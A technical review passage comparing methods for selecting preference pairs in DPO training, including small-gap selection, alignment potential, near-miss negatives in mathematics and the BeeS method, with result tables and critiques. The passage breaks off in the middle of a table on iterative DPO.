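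One dataset, SHP, has 385,000 human preferences. The other three have synthetic labels: RLHFlow (100,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and UltraFeedback (61,000). Each rival method also kept 10% of the data. ZIP selects text that is hard to compress, and DiverseEvol selects examples that differ from those it has already chosen. Both come from research on ordinary instruction tuning. The table gives length-controlled and then raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

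| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.84 / 16.52 | 18.13 / 17.54 | 18.44 / 16.82 | 18.74 / 17.93 |
| Smallest gaps | 17.92 / 16.74 | 20.56 / 19.38 | 18.41 / 19.52 | 19.85 / 19.44 |
| Random | 16.58 / 15.49 | 19.60 / 18.57 | 17.53 / 17.49 | 18.57 / 18.13 |
| ZIP | 17.22 / 16.03 | 18.74 / 18.96 | 17.83 / 16.77 | 18.34 / 18.06 |
| DiverseEvol | 16.98 / 15.77 | 17.75 / 18.33 | 17.20 / 16.59 | 17.52 / 16.73 |
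| SDPO | 16.58 / 15.96 | 17.46 / 18.56 | 16.69 / 15.74 | 18.09 / 17.83 |

With length controlled, the rule beat the full dataset by 2.4 points on Skywork and 1.1 on RLHFlow, and roughly tied with it on SHP and UltraFeedback. Even a tie is useful, because the rule used only a tenth of the data. It beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none of these differences is convincing alone, although the rule was ahead of the random tenth on all four datasets. On Skywork, a random tenth beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, so more than half of the rule's 2.4-point gain there came from training on fewer pairs rather than from which pairs it chose.

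Qi and colleagues use the name SDPO for Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, but their comparison provides little evidence about that method. They describe it as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss and keeps half of UltraFeedback.

### Checks on length, budget and scoring model

Qi and colleagues also used their selections to train reward models, starting from gemma-2-2b-it. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which the reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. All their checks on length, selection budget and scoring model use this task, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. These are the results on Skywork:

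| Training pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 78.12% |
| Smallest gaps, scored by Llama 3 models | 75.88% |
| Smallest gaps, scored by Tulu 3 models | 75.02% |
| Smallest gaps, scored by Gemma 2 models | 74.85% |
| Smallest gaps after dividing each reward by response length | 74.16% |
| Longest pairs | 73.02% |
| Random | 71.89% |

The choice of scoring model made little difference. Qi and colleagues think this is because models largely agree on which pairs are difficult, though similar accuracies don't show how many pairs the three selections share.

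Response length explains part of the result. The selected responses were about 7% longer than average, and selecting the longest pairs gave more than a quarter of the rule's advantage over random selection. Dividing each reward by the response's length made the selection worse.

The budget mattered mainly when it was very small. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the pairs and 70.6% with 10%, then peaked at 71.1% with 15%. With larger shares, including the full dataset, accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 70.8%.

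The effect differed widely by skill, which the averages don't show. On Skywork, training on the pairs with the smallest gaps raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 68.9% with all pairs to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the 63.4% for a random tenth. On RLHFlow, reasoning accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 77.2% for all pairs and 75.6% for a random tenth. For reasoning, a random sample of either dataset would probably work better than the pairs with the smallest gaps.

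### The argument and the rule favour different pairs

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring small gaps. One is that these pairs have larger gradients. The other is that the model is most uncertain about them, as measured by the entropy of the probability $p$ that it assigns to the label:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta)$$

The two quantities agree for positive gaps but not for negative ones.

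| Implicit reward gap | Gradient weight | Entropy | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 5 |

Entropy is highest at a gap of zero, so it supports keeping the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps. The rule instead keeps the smallest signed gaps, which the weight supports because it continues to rise as the gap becomes more negative. This ranking starts with pairs where the scoring model confidently prefers the response labeled as rejected.

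Qi and colleagues leave negative gaps out of their argument, reasoning that well-aligned preference data should have gaps of zero or more. Real datasets don't meet this condition. Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model contradicted 20–30% of labels. If the scoring model contradicts even half that share, at least 10% of the pairs have negative gaps, and these pairs fill the entire selection.

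The length of the selected responses is weak evidence that this happened. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to produce gaps far from zero. Pairs selected for gaps near zero would therefore probably contain shorter responses than average.

The rule may therefore work for a different reason from the one the paper gives. If most of the selected labels are right, the scoring model is wrong about these pairs, and the new model may make the same mistakes and learn from the corrections. If many of the labels are wrong, the rule is selecting labelling errors. Comparing the rule with selection by smallest absolute gap, at the same budget, would show whether the benefit comes from borderline pairs or from pairs where the scoring model disagrees with the label.

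### A small gap has two meanings

Even when the implicit reward gap is close to zero, the two responses may differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. Suppose two pairs each have a gap of 0.1, and therefore a loss of 0.644. One pair contains two pancake recipes that differ only in wording. The other contains two fluent answers about a medicine, one of which gives ten times the safe dose.

The model has almost nothing to learn from the recipe pair, whose label may be arbitrary, but it has not yet learned an important difference in the medicine pair. Both pairs have the same loss, gap and gradient weight, so a rule can't separate them using only these quantities. It also needs an estimate of how large each gap should be.

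In DPO's derivation, a pair's implicit reward gap under the ideal policy equals its true reward gap. Huang and colleagues use the true gap as a target and measure how far a pair's implicit gap is from it.

### From M_1 to M_AP

Write $\Delta^*$ for the gap in true reward, $\Delta_r$ for the external gap and $\Delta$ for the current implicit gap. The simplest measure is the distance between the true and current gaps:

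$$M_1 = |\Delta^* - \Delta|$$

This has two practical problems. Nobody can observe the true reward, so Huang and colleagues substitute a reward model's scores. The absolute value is also a poor match for DPO. If the implicit gap is already larger than the target, $M_1$ is positive, but another DPO step would widen the gap further instead of correcting it. Removing the absolute value gives such pairs a negative score:

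$$M_+ = \Delta_r - \Delta$$

A reward model makes mistakes, however, and $M_+$ is largest where the reward model and the policy disagree most. Huang and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each gap separately and call the result alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_r| - |\Delta|$$

The last row of the table is the real mislabelled pair from their paper mentioned earlier, and the others are invented.

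| Pair | External gap | Implicit gap | $M_1$ | $M_+$ | $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to learn | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Already learned | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Past the target | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Wrong label | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

All three measures distinguish the pair not yet learned from the one with little to learn, which the implicit gap alone could not do. They differ on the last two rows.

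In the real pair, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and tells the model to write "No answer" if the passage doesn't say. The passage doesn't say, so "No answer" is correct. But the reward model scored a wrong answer higher, and that answer became the chosen response. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for the wrong answer and −3.4 for the correct one. The pair's $M_+$ is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would put it among the most valuable pairs. Its $M_{AP}$ is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

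### What the absolute values protect against and what they discard

The reward model also assigned the labels in this dataset, so the external gap is never negative, and only the absolute value around the implicit gap affects the score. Implicit gaps of −5.5 and +5.5 have the same absolute value, so a pair that the policy has learned well gets the same score as a pair that it strongly ranks in the opposite order to the label.

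This protects training from pairs in which the reward model is wrong and the policy is right. To check this, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs by each measure, sampled 1,000 from each group and asked GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4 agreed with the labels significantly more often for pairs selected with $M_{AP}$ than for pairs selected with $M_+$.

The same step also discards pairs that the policy really does get wrong. Suppose the reward model correctly prefers an answer that avoids a common misconception, while the policy strongly prefers the answer that repeats it. The gaps could again be 6.2 and −5.5, and $M_{AP}$ would again be 0.7. The formula uses only the sizes of the two gaps, so the result is the same whichever model is wrong. A developer with reliable labels would lose some of the most useful corrections by using $M_{AP}$. If the reward model makes many confident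 errors, the benefit of removing them may outweigh that loss.

### Tests on existing pairs

Every DPO implicit reward is zero before training, so $M_{AP}$ would reduce to the external gap. Huang and colleagues avoid this by borrowing the reward from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This reward measures how likely the response is per token, not how much preference training has changed its likelihood. High alignment potential in the paper's experiments therefore means that the reward model gives two responses very different scores while the starting model gives them about the same likelihood per token. This signal is sensible, but it is further from the DPO loss than the derivation suggests.

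They selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, from datasets that other researchers had built by sampling answers to UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on these pairs, mainly with SimPO. Selecting pairs with large external gaps or small absolute implicit gaps improved on the starting models, but selecting by $M_{AP}$ gave the best result on every benchmark. Compared with a random 40%, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

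$M_{AP}$ also came first in a test with DPO on Gemma and in a test with Llama pairs labelled by PairRM, a different reward model. So its advantage doesn't depend entirely on SimPO or on one reward model.

### Putting the two gaps on one scale

Subtracting one gap from another only makes sense if both use the same units, and a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Beta sets the scale of the implicit reward, so $M_{AP}$ ranks pairs by external gap alone as beta approaches zero, and by smallest absolute implicit gap alone as beta grows without limit.

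Huang and colleagues divide each gap by its standard deviation across the dataset, then score a pair by subtracting a constant, $\alpha$, times the implicit gap from the external gap. Changing $\alpha$ can reverse how two pairs rank. Suppose the first pair has an external gap of 2.0 standard deviations and an implicit gap of 1.0, and the second has an external gap of 1.0 and an implicit gap of 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, their scores are 1.50 and 0.95, so the first pair ranks higher. With $\alpha$ at 2.5, the scores are −0.50 and 0.75, so the second pair ranks higher.

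They considered five values of $\alpha$, from 0.25 to 5, and used values between 0.5 and 5 in different experiments. They acknowledge that having to tune $\alpha$ is a limitation. The theory specifies a target gap, but a developer has to find by trial how much weight to give the implicit gap.

### Selecting from pairs the model generates

Huang and colleagues also applied the measure to new data. Each starting model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then rewrote the prompts into new ones and answered those in the same way. Huang and colleagues scored the answers with ArmoRM and paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. They then added the 10,000 new pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ to the pairs from the original prompts and trained the model on the combined data.

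For comparison, they added either 10,000 pairs with large external gaps, following an earlier method called eva, or pairs from 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives results for DPO. Each cell shows the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Added pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 / 28.3 / 23.6 | 54.0 / 46.1 / 46.0 |
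| More UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 / 41.7 / 35.0 | 62.6 / 62.2 / 56.4 |
| New prompts, large external gap | 40.0 / 40.7 / 31.4 | 63.3 / 62.1 / 56.0 |
| New prompts, high $M_{AP}$ | 42.8 / 45.0 / 35.4 | 63.9 / 64.5 / 56.6 |

Adding any of the three sets improved results far more than the choice of set did. $M_{AP}$ was best throughout, but its length-controlled win rate was only 0.1 points higher than that of ordinary UltraFeedback prompts for Llama and 1.3 points higher for Gemma. Its lead in raw win rate was larger, at 3.3 and 2.4 points, so some of the benefit may come from longer answers. With SimPO, its length-controlled lead was 8.0 points for Llama but only 0.4 for Gemma.

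In another version, they selected pairs first and then rewrote their prompts. Models trained with DPO on the $M_{AP}$ data scored slightly lower on the length-controlled measure than those trained on the ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, at 42.0% against 42.7% for Llama and 62.1% against 62.6% for Gemma. High alignment potential in the original pair doesn't guarantee that a rewritten prompt will produce an equally useful pair.

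The measure did better in a test of dataset size. Gemma trained with SimPO on 30,000 selected pairs scored 2.3 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points higher on Arena-Hard than Gemma trained on about 60,000 pairs from the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

### Why training on the largest distance can be faster

Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest $M_1$ takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The reason can be shown with one prompt that has $n$ possible responses. A response's error is its implicit reward minus its true reward. Under the ideal policy, the two rewards can still differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, so the errors are all equal but not necessarily zero. Their variance $V$ therefore measures how far the policy is from the ideal one.

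For a pair of responses, $M_1$ is the absolute difference between their errors. With the best possible learning rate, one DPO step replaces both errors with their average. This lowers the variance by

$$\frac{M_1^2}{2n}$$

Training on a random pair lowers $V$ by a fraction $1/n$ on average. The pair with the largest $M_1$ consists of the responses with the highest and lowest errors, and training on it lowers $V$ by a fraction of at least $2/n$. With ten responses, each step lowers $V$ by 10% on average with random pairs and by at least 20% with the largest $M_1$. Reducing the policy's distance from the ideal to a tenth of its initial value then takes about 44 steps with random pairs and at most 21 with the largest $M_1$. In their simulations with ten responses, the speed-up was about sixfold.

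The proof assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, so a step on one pair leaves the errors of all other responses unchanged. In a language model, the same parameters affect every response. A step on a pair with a large distance can therefore increase the errors of thousands of other responses, and a pair with a modest distance can be more valuable because a step on it reduces the errors of many.

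The theorem also concerns $M_1$ with the true reward, not $M_{AP}$ with a reward model's scores. It assumes that training uses the true probability of each preference, whereas a dataset has only one label per pair, which may be wrong. With the reward model's scores, $M_1$ would rank the mislabelled Zulu pair near the top, which is the error $M_{AP}$ is designed to prevent. The proof selects a new pair after every step, while the experiments rank the dataset once before training. The theorem supports the idea of training on pairs far from their target, but not the specific formula.

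### Near-miss answers in mathematics

There is less of the ambiguity in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. Two solutions can look almost identical even when only one is right. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a customer who pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80 in its first four steps, but then uses the price before the discount in the final subtraction.

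*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACE, a method for building such pairs deliberately. A model writes two solutions to each problem. If one is right and one wrong, they form a pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model a failed solution and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected version. The corrected solution becomes the chosen response and a failed one the rejected response. A filter then removes the corrected solution's final answer and keeps the pair only if the model can derive that answer again from the remaining steps.

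PACE was compared with DPO-R1, which samples up to 16 solutions per problem and pairs a correct one with a wrong one. Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DPO-R1, 2 samples | DPO-R1, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

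PACE took about a fifth to a quarter as long per problem as DPO-R1 with 16 samples. Its accuracy advantage is small, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points across three runs. When every method trained on 5,000 pairs, PACE scored 21.9 on Llama and DPO-R1 scored between 21.3 and 21.4.

Changing the rejected response gives better evidence for near misses. Replacing the failed solutions with random negatives lowered Llama's score from 22.2 to 19.8, below the 21.7 it scored with two sampled solutions and no corrections. The corrected solutions seem to have helped only when paired with the mistakes they corrected.

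Rao and colleagues argue that these pairs lie close to the decision boundary and so give the model more information per update. However, they measured text similarity, not the implicit reward gap. The two solutions' embeddings, which represent their meaning as vectors, had an average similarity of about 0.95. PACE also resets the reference model to the current policy after each round, so every pair, near miss or not, starts the next round with an implicit reward gap of exactly zero. The benefit more likely comes from what the two responses share, which concentrates the update on the error.

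*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing mistakes, meaning well-formatted solutions that a reward model rates highly but whose answers are wrong. DPO then used these as rejected responses and the target model's own correct solutions as chosen responses. The target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

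| Model | No DPO | DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | DPO, plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The plausible mistakes improved each model by about half a point or less, while ordinary mistakes made all three worse. In one example, the reward model gave the plausible wrong solution 3.34 and the correct one 3.21. $M_{AP}$ would rank this pair low because an external gap of −0.13 suggests there is nothing to learn from it, although checking the answer shows that one solution is right and the other wrong. The external gap fails as a target in this setting because the reward model misses the same errors as the policy.

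Near misses still need a check that the rejected answer is wrong. When Di and colleagues dropped this check and ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the earlier reinforcement learning, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.28 to 26.99. With the check, it rose to 34.53.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports DPO on Nemotron-8B using solutions written by a smaller model, with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as chosen and rejected. Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Some of the benefit of training on mathematics pairs must therefore come from something other than correct answers, such as format or style.

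Checkable answers also make it safer to train on large negative gaps. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, study pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and score them by the squared gradient weight divided by the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the gap changes. It equals $p(1-p)$, which peaks at a gap of zero, so the score favours pairs that the model gets confidently wrong over borderline ones. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero,

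$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{-\Delta}$$

This score falls steadily as the signed gap rises, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Qi and colleagues' rule. It gives a high rank to the confident errors that $M_{AP}$ discards. SAGE, the method Wu and colleagues use in training, applies the formula to each response separately, adds the results and divides by the total length, so its order can differ. They report that SAGE beats both the full dataset and random subsets of the same size on mathematics benchmarks, but they trained with a related loss called NCA instead of DPO.

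The high-curvature pairs that SAGE avoids produced gradient spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for the pairs it keeps. Being close to the decision boundary may therefore be a disadvantage, at least in this setting.

Wu and colleagues also found that the ranking changes considerably during training. They scored 4,134 pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250 of a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the rank correlation between early and late scores was below 0.5. SAGE therefore rescores pairs during training. A ranking computed once, with a different model, may no longer identify the policy's mistakes by the middle of the run.

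## Large reward gaps as a sign of a reliable label

Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest reward gaps because they doubt the labels on pairs with small gaps. If a reward model scores two responses nearly equally, a small error could have decided which one won. If it scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, only a large error could have reversed the label, and the difference between the responses is probably clear enough to learn from. Researchers who favor small gaps instead take the label as given and look for what the model has yet to learn.

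### Labels are more reliable when the gap is large

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the link between reward gaps and label reliability on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the data and used it to compute the absolute reward gap, which they call the preference difference, for 512 training pairs. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair 12 times.

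Among the 20% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time, and more than half of the pairs got the same verdict in all 12 comparisons. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, agreement was below 50%, no better than chance. Each group has only about 102 pairs, so the standard errors are 4 to 5 points, but the difference between the groups is much larger.

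More labels per pair would also reduce the noise, but collecting them is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of people who prefer one response over the other takes 97 labels if people are evenly split and 35 if nine in ten agree.

They also give a theoretical reason to prefer large gaps. Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers the chosen response, and $\Delta$ the model's reward gap. An ideal loss would count both possible verdicts, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, whereas ordinary training counts only the recorded one. For one pair, the squared difference between these two losses is

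$$(1-p)^2\,\Delta^2$$

Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and similar across pairs. But the factors are not independent, because $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ once the model's gaps are accurate. The error is then zero at a gap of 0, where both verdicts give the same loss, peaks at about 0.078 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 4. The formula is therefore a reason to prefer large gaps to moderate ones, but not to gaps near zero. A better objection to pairs with tiny gaps is that their labels are weak evidence of which response is better.

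### How noise shrinks the learned reward

Deng and colleagues explain the value of large gaps through an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true reward gap of a pair is $m$, and whoever or whatever labels it acts as if the gap were $m + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random error. A model trained on many such labels learns a gap $\hat m$ that matches the average label:

$$\sigma(\hat m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m + \zeta)\big]$$

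Suppose the true gap is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Without errors, the better response would win 88.1% of the time. An error of +2 raises this to 98.2%, but an error of −2 lowers it to 50%. The average is 74.1%, which corresponds to a learned gap of only 1.05. The errors average to zero, yet they nearly halve the gap, because the sigmoid flattens at high values and a positive error therefore raises the win rate less than an equal negative error lowers it. As the errors grow without limit, the win rate approaches 50% and the learned gap approaches zero.

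Selecting pairs with a large noisy gap, $m + \zeta$, has the opposite effect. A given error is less likely to reverse a label when the gap is large. The selection also favours pairs whose errors were positive, so their labels overstate how strong the preference is. In the example, keeping only the pairs with a noisy gap of 4 gives a learned gap of 4, twice the true one. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and suggest that it can offset the shrinkage.

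The argument doesn't establish how many pairs to keep for the two effects to cancel. If the selected labels never conflict, the loss also keeps falling as the rewards grow, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the errors average to zero and are unrelated to those features. It also assumes that the errors are small compared with the gap, but the conclusion holds for symmetric errors of any size.

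When errors in the reward are consistent, such as a preference for long answers, the pairs with the largest noisy gaps will often be those that differ most in length. Selecting them makes the bias worse.

Even when the assumptions hold, shrinkage alone is a weak reason to discard data. In DPO, halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling beta, so a developer could undo uniform shrinkage by lowering beta and keep all the pairs. Selection needs some further benefit to be worthwhile, such as removing pairs in which the worse response is labeled as preferred.

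Inflation also makes one of Lin and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They report that reward models trained on pairs with large gaps had higher calibrated accuracy, but this measure is computed from the model's own reward gaps, so larger gaps can raise it without correcting any rankings. They also found that the resulting policies gave better answers with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is stronger evidence. They say that the conclusion extends to DPO.

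### Positive, near-zero and negative gaps

Deng and colleagues compared different parts of the range by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time. The pairs came from HH, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They computed the external gaps with an 8B Skywork reward model. For the implicit gaps, they trained a copy of the 3B model on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset.

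After removing extreme outliers, they took the pairs with the most positive gaps, a random sample of pairs with gaps between −1 and 1, and the pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers. These are the win rates:

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| External gap, most positive | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
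| External gap, near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| External gap, most negative | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Implicit gap, most positive | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Both gaps large (BeeS) | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Training on pairs with strongly negative gaps gave poor results on every dataset, whichever reward gap was used to select them. On HH, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit gaps matched training on all 86,372. Pairs with near-zero gaps did slightly worse than random pairs, except when they were selected by the external gap on UltraFeedback and HH, where they did 8 to 10 points worse.

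Neither gap was reliable alone. Selecting pairs with large external gaps did no better than random selection on HH, probably because the reward model's training had not prepared it for that kind of dialogue, as Deng and colleagues suggest. On the summaries, selecting pairs with large implicit gaps gave a win rate of 30.75%, far below the 46.50% for random pairs.

Training on the full set of summaries also gave worse results than training on 2,000 random pairs, so something in the data seems to push the model away from summaries that GPT-4 rates highly. A scoring model trained on a sample of those labels would learn the same pattern and assign the largest reward gaps to the pairs that show it most strongly. That would explain the failure, but no experiment tested it.

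The results for negative gaps also appear to contradict Qi and colleagues, whose rule ranks the most negative implicit gaps first, but the two studies used different scoring models. In Deng and colleagues' setup, a negative gap means that a pair conflicts with the usual pattern in its own dataset. Qi and colleagues used a published model that had learned its preferences from other data, so some of their negative gaps may have marked useful corrections.

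### Bad labels are as easy to learn as good ones

During training, the loss fell quickly on pairs with either the most positive or the most negative reward gaps, but levelled off at a higher value on pairs with gaps near zero. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn bad preferences as easily as good ones.

At the start of training, swapping the labels of a pair reverses the direction of its DPO gradient without changing the gradient's size, so the model can learn either label equally fast.

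This is compatible with the work of Gao and colleagues, who call a pair difficult when its held-out loss is high. A reversed label can be nearly impossible to predict from other pairs and still take only a few steps to learn when the model trains on that pair.

Selecting pairs by the absolute size of the gap, as Lin and colleagues do with their preference difference, picks pairs with large negative gaps as well as large positive ones. This is safe if few pairs have large negative gaps. If many do, the selected data would include the worst training pairs along with the best.

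### How BeeS combines the gaps

Deng and colleagues found that external and implicit gaps were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative external gap, and vice versa. Two reward models with similar benchmark scores could also disagree. Of several sampled answers, the ones that one model scored highest and lowest often got similar scores from the other. In contrast, implicit gaps from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, so a small model can score pairs for a larger one.

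Their method, Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection (BeeS), gives a high rank only to pairs that the different sources support. It works as follows:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data, here 2,000 pairs.
2. Compute every pair's external gap with a reward model and its implicit gap with the small model, leaving out beta.
3. Turn each gap into a number between 0 and 1.
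4. Combine the numbers and keep the pairs with the highest results.

For step 3, BeeS sets a lower limit $L$ of −2 and an upper limit $U$ near the top of the range, where few pairs remain above it. A gap $g$ between these limits becomes

$$p = \frac{g - L}{U - L}$$

Gaps outside the limits become 0 or 1. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the numbers from the two sources, the combined probability that the label is right is

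$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose $U$ is 8 for both sources. A pair with an external gap of 4 and an implicit gap of 4 gets a probability of 0.6 from each source, and these combine to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. A second pair with an external gap of 7 and an implicit gap of −1 gets 0.9 and 0.1, which combine to 0.5. The first pair ranks higher despite its smaller external gap because the second pair's two probabilities cancel out.

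These numbers are useful for ranking, but they are not real probabilities. With these limits, a gap of zero gives 0.2 instead of 0.5, so a source that scores both responses equally counts as evidence against the label. Two gaps of zero combine to 0.06. The formula also assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true preference. If the reward model and the small model both favour long answers, BeeS counts the same bias twice.

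In the experiments with 2,000 pairs, BeeS was the only selection rule that did well on all three datasets. Its largest advantage was on the summaries, where it scored 83.25%, compared with 66.25% for the better rule that used a single gap.

### Results with a tenth of the data

The main tests train Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, starting from either the base model after supervised fine-tuning or Meta's Instruct model. Llama-UltraFeedback has the same kind of prompts as UltraFeedback, but its responses are the ones a reward model ranked best and worst among five answers sampled from the Instruct model. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

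| Training pairs | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 / 6.7 | 22.9 / 22.6 | 9.6 / 6.7 | 22.9 / 22.6 |
| Random 10% | 12.3 / 11.0 | 22.7 / 24.6 | 11.6 / 9.5 | 31.5 / 31.9 |
| Large external gap | 16.6 / 14.8 | 26.3 / 25.2 | 21.1 / 18.6 | 35.1 / 34.8 |
| Large implicit gap | 19.3 / 17.8 | 29.7 / 29.4 | 18.9 / 16.3 | 33.7 / 32.9 |
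| BeeS | 19.5 / 19.1 | 30.0 / 30.5 | 21.7 / 20.0 | 36.4 / 36.5 |
| All | 17.3 / 15.3 | 28.6 / 26.5 | 19.9 / 16.5 | 32.3 / 32.4 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by about 4 points in raw win rate in all four settings. The length-controlled gains were smaller, between 1.4 and 4.1 points. Most of the benefit came from choosing large gaps, since BeeS was only 0.2 to 1.3 points ahead of selection by the better single gap on the length-controlled measure. But the implicit gap was better on UltraFeedback and the external gap on Llama-UltraFeedback, so a developer who combines them doesn't have to guess which to use.

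Compared with training on the full dataset, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate of other models by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, though the 14B model's raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. Training on the selected pairs also beat training on the full dataset with three related losses, IPO, KTO and SLiC.

Deng and colleagues trained each model once and report no error bars because they consider such experiments expensive and fairly robust. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more convincing than most of the individual differences.

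Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of pairs needed. At the lower beta, training on 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS worked about as well as training on the full Llama-UltraFeedback dataset, which is 20 times larger. A small beta keeps the gradient weight from shrinking too soon on pairs with large gaps.

Training on pairs with large gaps can also lead to the runaway growth that is possible in theory. Models trained with a beta of 0.01 for two epochs on 6,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected responses from −600 to −4,600, a severe case of likelihood displacement. These changes imply an average implicit reward gap of about 30, although a gap of 5 already gives the label a probability of 99.3%.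 A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented the problem.

### Selection in iterative DPO

In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes answers, a reward model picks the best and worst, and training continues on these pairs. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each and compared training on all the pairs with training on the 5,000 that BeeS ranked highest. The table again gives length-controlled and raw win rates.

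| Round | Base, all pairs | Base, BeeS | Instruct, all pairs | Instruct, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
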